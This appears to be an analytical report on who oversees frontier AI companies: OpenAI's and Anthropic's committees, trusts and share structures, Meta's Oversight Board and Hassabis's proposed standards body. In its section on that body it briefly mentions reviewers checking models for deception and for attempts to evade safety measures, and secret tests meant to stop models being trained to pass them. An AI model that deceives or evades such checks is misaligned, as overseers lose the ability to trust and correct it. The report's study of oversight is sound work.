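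The committee has since gained a member with the right technical background. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Until then, all ten of the foundation's directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. Both attorneys general had required the foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, and Christiano's appointment seems to meet that condition about a month before the deadline.

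A committee can also learn about problems directly from employees. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety committee and two other groups there. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside safety organisations, and they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But if they are right that the remaining staff are afraid to raise concerns, the committee is losing one of its few ways to get information that has not passed through managers.

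### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee became public much later, in October 2026, when the company disclosed it in the filing for its planned public share sale. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither is an Anthropic manager. Narasimhan has relevant experience from an industry in which a regulator can block a product from sale, but neither man is an AI specialist.

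Anthropic's committee could be powerful despite having only two members, because Delaware law would let the board give it full authority over releases. The board could also limit it to reading reports and making suggestions. So far, the public knows more about the committee's members than about its powers, and there is no record of the committee using them comparable to Kolter's testimony. For now, OpenAI's committee is the only one at a frontier company with a publicly documented power to halt a model and some evidence of having used it.

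The filing describes one arrangement that could weaken independent oversight elsewhere on the board. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because its trust elects most of the directors. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The safety committee is a separate body, but members of the nominating committee have some influence over which directors will be available to serve on it.

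### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large developers mostly rely on committees with broader duties. Microsoft's directors assign responsible AI to their Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The company's safety framework leaves decisions about individual models to senior executives but subjects the process to internal audit. Meta's directors have an audit and risk oversight committee, but the company's framework leaves decisions about frontier models to a group of company leaders. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he would probably replace a committee that blocked a model he wanted to release.

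Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee is the obvious place for such questions at Google, though it grew out of an antitrust case rather than concern about AI. Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. The framework of Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is even vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found no structured way for the company to report risks to senior managers or the board.

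Google, Meta and SpaceX, though not Microsoft, have since signed the White House accord. A directors' committee set up under the accord would have better information than most directors get today, because it would have the auditors' reports. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it would not necessarily have explicit power to halt a release.

### What the safety frameworks say about boards

The December 2025 scoring study by Stelling and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these arrangements. It rated each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, including risk oversight by a board committee. A score of 0% meant that the document did not mention the subject, 25% that it partly covered it, and 90% that it covered it comprehensively. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the results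 for consistency across companies.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board oversight. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review managers' decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Under Naver's, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approved the policy and received reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because of its trust, while ten of the other companies scored zero.

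Naver's result shows that a high score can mean little. Its framework gives the board the final say, but Naver promises directors almost no information about the questions they would decide. The framework scored only 10% on reporting risks to senior managers and directors, and 10% overall.

The researchers acknowledge the limits of their method. They looked only at safety frameworks, so Microsoft was among the nine low scorers even though its directors do assign AI to a committee. A company can also write a good rule and then break it. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the customary document describing its evaluations. The researchers also did not judge whether a process was any good, so a committee that received a misleading report on every model could score as well as one that received accurate reports. Although they published their reasoning,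 another team might reasonably have scored some companies one step higher or lower.

Several of the documents are now out of date, including the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version in which the company no longer promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short, and it published a long explanation of the change. Anthropic's new safety and risk committee provides the board oversight that the earlier policy lacked, so the score would probably be higher today. This might be a poor trade, because the directors gained a committee but lost a written rule for when it should say no.

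OpenAI's 90% also needs qualification. The framework behind it dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and as of September 2026 it still did not mention that OpenAI had two boards. It gave "the Board" the power to reverse decisions without specifying which one, though the attorneys general's conditions mostly resolve this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain regards it as weaker than the original, partly because it applies mostly to released models rather than those OpenAI uses internally.

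Then in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One reason was that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, for which the existing text had no specific safeguards. OpenAI (2026) later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. A committee that oversees compliance with a framework is in a weak position when the company is still working out what the framework requires. The power to halt a release even when the thresholds allow it is most valuable then, because the committee can use its own judgment instead.

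### How ordinary companies handle AI

Most large companies buy AI or build modest systems, and their directors seldom create a new committee for it. They most often assign AI oversight to the audit committee, which already oversees internal controls and often cybersecurity. Its members work with internal auditors and are used to asking for evidence, but they also have a heavy workload in financial reporting and are more likely to be accountants than engineers. Banks can use the risk committees that regulators require. Other companies choose a technology committee, or a governance committee if they see AI mainly as a matter of ethics and reputation.

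Disclosure of these arrangements has grown quickly. The accounting firm EY reviewed Fortune 100 companies' filings in 2025 and found that 40% had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11% the year before. The share that named AI among the risks their boards oversee rose from 16% to 48%. Some of this increase probably reflects better reporting of what boards already did. Filings also reveal little about how much time committees spend on AI, and none of these companies needs to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

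Shareholders have given more support to proposals for information about AI than to proposals for new board committees. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to publish reports on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. The proposals failed but won about 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. A proposal that year for Amazon to set up a board committee on AI won only about a tenth of the vote. A shareholder proposal to add AI to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee also failed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes, so the proposal could not have passed without their support.

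## Can a trust or a foundation hold directors to a public purpose?

A trust or foundation can keep investors from replacing directors who put a company's mission ahead of its profits. It gives much weaker protection against the company's founders and staff, because a board cannot run an AI company without them. For example, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back.

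According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, shareholders can usually elect directors, remove them and hold them to their legal duties, and companies often pay directors in shares. At OpenAI, a foundation now elects the directors, and at Anthropic, a trust elects most of them. Both companies have also become public benefit corporations, which changes the directors' legal duties. Neither step prevents directors from owning shares.

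### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can support a good cause only if they can connect it to shareholders' interests. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 to give directors more freedom. Directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit the company names in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale.

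The difference matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the harm to the public and turned him down. An AI company might face a similar choice if a rich buyer wanted its models without their safeguards.

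Delaware law permits such decisions but rarely requires them. As under the business judgment rule, a judge will defer to informed directors with no personal stake, unless they chose something that no sensible person would approve. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. It can choose its own measures, and it need not publish the report unless its certificate requires it to.

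Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing has therefore made lawsuits much easier to bring. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and at that price about 22,500 shares are enough. Many pension funds could buy that many. The duty gives members of the public no claim against the directors, even if a model has harmed them.

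A shareholder who did sue would have to show that the directors had neglected a purpose nobody knows how to measure. The long-term benefit of humanity has no unit and may take decades to appear, whereas profit is reported every quarter. The purpose can also support opposite decisions. One director can argue that responsible development requires holding back a dangerous model, while another argues for releasing it because a less careful rival would otherwise lead the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its AI research. Directors who believe this can easily come to think that what is good for the business is also good for humanity.

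Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. There are few precedents among listed public benefit corporations, which include the glasses maker Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and none could do comparable harm. OpenAI's certificate goes further than the law requires by excluding shareholders' interests from safety decisions, while Anthropic's directors may still weigh financial interests against safety.

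A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware's default rules, the board and shareholders with a majority of the vote must approve the change. Anthropic's founders now control such a majority, so the main obstacle is the board, and the trust has the right to choose most of its members.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

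| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
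| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. The founders' single share carries a majority of that vote by itself, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund separate from the trust. At that ratio, the seven founders' combined shares amount to roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but they have just over half of the general vote.

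The founders must use the share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share lapses after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This gave the founders extra voting power for the first time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock, a class for investors, elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a detailed account by a pseudonymous writer (loops, 2026). The founders' share now decides all three seats. The trust and the founders can together choose the entire board, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

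Outside investors therefore have almost no say in choosing Anthropic's directors. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, but both hold Class N shares. Founder control is common in technology. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic is unusual because its founders do not control a majority of the board.

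### The trustees

The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, so three of the present four could pick a fifth. This keeps the choice away from managers and investors, but it also makes a poor run of appointments hard for anyone outside the group to correct. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who questioned the founders' role in choosing the first trustees, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

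Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees. He left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds may matter less than they seem to, since trustees do not assess models, but they do have to judge whether a prospective director could assess one or at least tell when managers were playing down a problem.

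A trustee has no financial stake in Anthropic, but can leave to work there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, did so in August 2026, when he became the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who hope to work at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive.

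The trustees' formal powers are narrow. They elect and remove directors and advise the company's leaders, but according to Anthropic's filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy, Popular AI reported. The certificate in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. loops inferred that this notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors. A Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions. It can if its directors hold a majority and agree with it, but the right to notice alone does not let it block a decision.

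It is also difficult to hold the trustees to their task. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a goal rather than particular people, so no beneficiary can sue the trustees for neglecting that goal. The trust agreement instead gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, though the trust exists partly to restrain both. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

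The trustees must notify the directors' nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and the committee can reportedly refer an appointment or removal by the trust to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Some check of this kind is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could go badly wrong. But Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee and so helps decide when the employees vote. The trust's power also depends on how large a majority of employees is needed to overrule it.

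### Four votes against three

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trust's four directors consider too dangerous, and the other three directors side with the managers. If everyone attends, the board votes four to three to stop the release. If one of the trust's seats is empty, or one of its directors must withdraw over a conflict of interest, the vote is three to three. If one of the four changes sides, a majority supports the release.

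The trust has already lost its majority this way. It appointed Vas Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, which apparently brought its directors to four. One of them, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops described the board. The trust's directors had held a majority for less than six weeks, then lacked one for at least four and a half months while the company prepared for one of the largest share sales in history.

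Before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. He would have decided a three-to-three vote under those conditions. It is unclear whether this rule still applies after the listing. If it does not, a tied motion fails, as it would on most boards.

A tied board vote blocks a model's release if managers need the board's approval, but not if they may release the model unless the board objects. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. Unless an internal rule requires board approval, a tie would leave managers free to release the model.

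According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the approver refused, the seat could stay empty and the trust would be back to three votes out of six.

The count also depends on the trust's directors voting together. They have no duty to follow the trustees' wishes and must use their own judgment about the company's interests and its public purpose. If the trustees dislike the result, they can remove a director and elect another, but that takes time and a suitable candidate, and the company could start selling a model before the new director's first meeting. A rule that let the trustees name a temporary director as soon as a seat fell empty would remove much of this risk.

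### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had fewer formal limits in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. Its six directors fully controlled the commercial business and chose their own successors. Investors could not vote them out, and Microsoft had no board seat even though it had committed about $13 billion.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed the remaining director, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

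In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Shivon Zilis's later testimony that the board had complained about the launch supports the first claim. Toner was a party to the dispute, however, and OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to Altman's dismissal. It also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

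The review and Toner's account conflict less than they seem to, because directors who no longer believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model has alarmed them.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

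On 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review.

The directors gave way because most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could all leave at short notice for a rival with enough money and computers to employ them. No court had overruled the directors, and no investor had outvoted them. Some of the damage was avoidable, because the board gave the staff no convincing explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board with its evidence in order and a respected successor ready might have held out, though we can't tell from one case whether that would have been enough.

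### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

In December 2024 the board that followed proposed giving up the non-profit's control of OpenAI's commercial business, which would become a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit owned shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the plan to give up control. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still in control.

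The failure of OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control is the best evidence that a non-profit structure can protect a mission. OpenAI's directors, managers and investors were ready for the change, but the attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the law reserves a charity's assets for its charitable purpose. Anthropic began as a company, so public officials have no comparable history to defend in the case of its trust.

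In April 2025, while the attorneys general were considering the plan, OpenAI set up a commission to advise it on the non-profit's future work. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to governors of California, convened it, and its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. The commission consulted community groups and reported in July, and OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations. The commission could only advise, and it mainly considered how the non-profit could do good with its money rather than how it could control a company that builds frontier models. Taylor's testimony a year later that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" suggests that OpenAI's leaders still see its role mainly as giving money.

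The foundation still has more complete legal control than Anthropic's trust, because its control covers every director rather than four of seven, and founders have no special share they could use to counter it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants.

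Two features weaken that control in practice. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to vote to dismiss themselves. The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so its ability to fund good causes rises and falls with the share price. Its directors can sincerely believe that a profitable launch serves humanity because it pays for medical research. Aprill said that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trust avoids the second problem because its share carries no right to profits.

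### What founders, staff and suppliers can still do

A clash like the one at OpenAI would unfold differently at Anthropic. If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders' share could keep him on the board as one of three directors whom the trust cannot remove. If the staff then threatened to leave, they might well force the four directors to resign, but the trustees would still be in office and could elect four more. At OpenAI, the people whom the staff wanted gone were also the only people who could choose their successors, so the board gave up its position when they left. Anthropic's separation of trustees from directors is an improvement, provided that the trustees are willing to face the same conflict again.

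The staff may be less willing than the trustees to accept the sacrifices that caution requires. Anthropic has attracted many people who worry about AI, and they might support a board that stopped a dangerous model. Many OpenAI employees also believed in its mission, but nearly all the staff sided with Altman over the board. They had shares to sell and a chief executive they trusted, and the board had told them almost nothing. If Anthropic's employees can vote on the trust's appointments, the outcome of a crisis could depend on how much the trustees had told them beforehand.

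Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts. In November 2026 Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N shares. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner describes supply agreements that set when Anthropic can draw on further financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He notes that suppliers' rights under these agreements do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

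Anthropic's bills could influence its directors more than any supplier's threat. The company has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which would cover that year's commitments, so it could afford a pause of a few weeks. A pause of a year or two would be much harder, because the company would still have to pay for computers it had ordered on the assumption of rapid growth. Directors elected by the trust would face the same finances as any other director, and the balancing duty would allow them to put the company's survival first.

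The founders' share will lapse as they leave, but the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL reported that once the founders' share lapses, Class A shareholders would elect the other three directors and the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Under Anthropic's plans, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the trust's share ended up with someone who does not support its mission. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. By then every trustee may have been chosen by earlier trustees whom the founders never met, and whether the trust keeps to the mission will depend on a long series of appointments by people who answer to almost nobody.

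## What independent boards outside the companies have been proposed?

During 2026 the chief executive of Google DeepMind, a law professor and a political theorist each proposed an outside body to oversee frontier AI, and three AI companies were reportedly planning one of their own. Faith groups have also convened bodies. The companies have signed only a voluntary accord with the White House, under which they hire auditors and report to their own directors. Meta's Oversight Board is the only large external board with a long enough record to judge, and it deals mainly with social media posts.

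### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board took its first cases in 2020. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. It put in $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. In *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced a further payment that covers its work through 2028. Meta could still decline to pay for 2029, which gives members some reason to stay on good terms with the company, but it has no quick way to punish the Board for a single decision.

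Facebook picked the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, and together they chose the other early members. The Board now finds its own candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they voted on a case. In July 2026 the Board had 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026).

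A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the Board, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. A panel of members drafts a decision, the whole Board reviews it, and Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta has said that it removes millions of pieces of content a day, while the Board has issued about 200 decisions in total. The rulings therefore matter mostly as precedents, and Meta largely decides how far to apply them to similar posts.

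The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended that the company suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

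The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations, but the same figure in Yoshino and Lemos's article includes those that Meta adopted only in part. The Board produced the count itself, and a clearer error message counts as much as a change to how Meta ranks posts. Still, the count shows that Meta often follows advice it could refuse, and most advisory ethics boards can't show that their advice is followed as often.

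The Board has had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra review before the company removed their posts. Facebook had not mentioned the programme when it asked the Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump, although the programme covered his account. The Board also cannot veto large policy changes. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised the company for making the changes hastily but couldn't reverse them.

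Meta has given outsiders the final say over individual posts, decisions that rarely affect it much, and kept control over how its products work. If an AI company copied this arrangement exactly, an outside board would rule on individual chatbot answers while managers still decided which models to train and release.

### What the Board's members recommend for AI

Several members nevertheless think the model can be adapted. One of them, the human rights lawyer Suzanne Nossel (2026), draws on her experience on the Board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective oversight of frontier AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Applied to AI, the comparison suggests that a company should give up some of its freedom before it has a profitable reason to misuse it.

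Nossel had already criticised Anthropic for leaving itself that freedom. In January 2026 the company published a "constitution", an 80-page document about the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel called the document heartening and earnest but "deeply alarming". According to Yoshino and Lemos, two of her complaints are that nothing enforces the constitution and that it recognises no rights for Claude's users. An outside board could enforce it by hearing cases in which the model or the company seems to have departed from the text.

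Yoshino and Lemos set out what an independent board would need. Its members should serve fixed, staggered terms, come from many parts of the world and lose their seats only for cause. The board should choose its own members and publish reasoned decisions, and the company should have to respond publicly to advice as well as to binding orders. The board should also have a duty to act, so that it can't avoid hard cases, and it should judge the company by standards that the company can't rewrite. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this purpose.

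That last idea applies only partly to AI. Human rights law includes many cases on when a government may restrict speech, and a board could apply the same principles to a chatbot that refuses to discuss a politician. It is much less help in deciding how much a model may assist a virologist, or what chance of losing control of a system is acceptable. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions are different, but reply that the underlying problem, how to constrain private companies with great power over the public, is the same. This is a good argument for the Board's funding and appointment rules, but a safety board would still need technical standards from elsewhere.

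In July 2026 the Oversight Board published tests of several companies' AI models and warned that some might be restricting free expression. It recommended that the companies publish policies for handling government demands that conflict with human rights law. But Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* pointed out that the Board has no formal way to influence companies other than Meta. The Board followed up in October with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

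### Hassabis's standards body

The most detailed plan for a new body is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI, run as a partnership between government and industry or as a self-regulator under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. The industry would provide most of the money, which the body would need to pay for first-rate researchers and a great deal of computing.

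The body would first decide which models count as "frontier", using benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that it would update as models improve. Developers of those models would share them for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safety measures, and signs of deception. They would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests that concern national security. At first they would develop the tests with the companies, but later they would write their own and keep them secret so that a company couldn't train a model to pass.

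In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposed a body whose tests would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis hoped to have it running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

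Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Approving the plan was easy because it did not yet require anyone to do anything.

### How FINRA works, and how far the comparison holds

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can demand their records, fine them and bar people from the business.

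Two features limit brokers' control over FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Public representatives must also outnumber industry representatives on its board.

AI resembles the securities business in some ways that favour this design. The technology changes faster than legislators can write rules, and most of the people who understand it work for the companies. An industry-funded body could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Careful companies also have an interest in rules that bind careless ones, since one bad accident could turn the public against all of them.

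The comparison is weaker on funding. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. An AI body would get most of its funding from a handful of companies, and any one of them could seriously damage it by leaving. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The three writers, two of whom had been chief AI officer or adviser at federal agencies, accept that a public majority on the board would help, but warn that public members can also acquire conflicts of interest over time.

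Safety is also hard to measure. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker kept clients' money in separate accounts, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues note that benchmarks become less useful as models improve, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the company changes the model. Testers now get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under secrecy agreements, whereas FINRA's members have to let it inspect their records.

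FINRA also never had to keep military secrets. A body with early access to every leading company's models would learn things about hacking and weapons that foreign spies would want to know. If it shared too little with the government, officials might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary, but if it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could effectively become one of them.

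Nguyen and colleagues propose solving the funding problem by splitting the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards, so that no AI company had financial influence over the definition of "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons, and the evaluators would be separate from both. This seems better than having a single body do everything with the companies' money, but someone, most likely Congress or a foundation, would have to provide the outside funding.

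Even with full legal powers, a self-regulator can fail. FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had received several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion, but had not followed them up properly. An AI body would face a similar danger if it waited for companies to bring it finished models. The attack on Hugging Face took place during OpenAI's internal tests, so a review in the 30 days before a release would probably have come too late to prevent it.

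ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* raises a different objection, that rivals such as China have no clear reason to listen to an American body. Hassabis's answer is, in effect, that any frontier model would have to pass the tests to be deployed in the American market, wherever its developer was based. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would then have a reason to cooperate, but the requirement would do little about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, or one that its developer uses only in China.

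### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against such a body.

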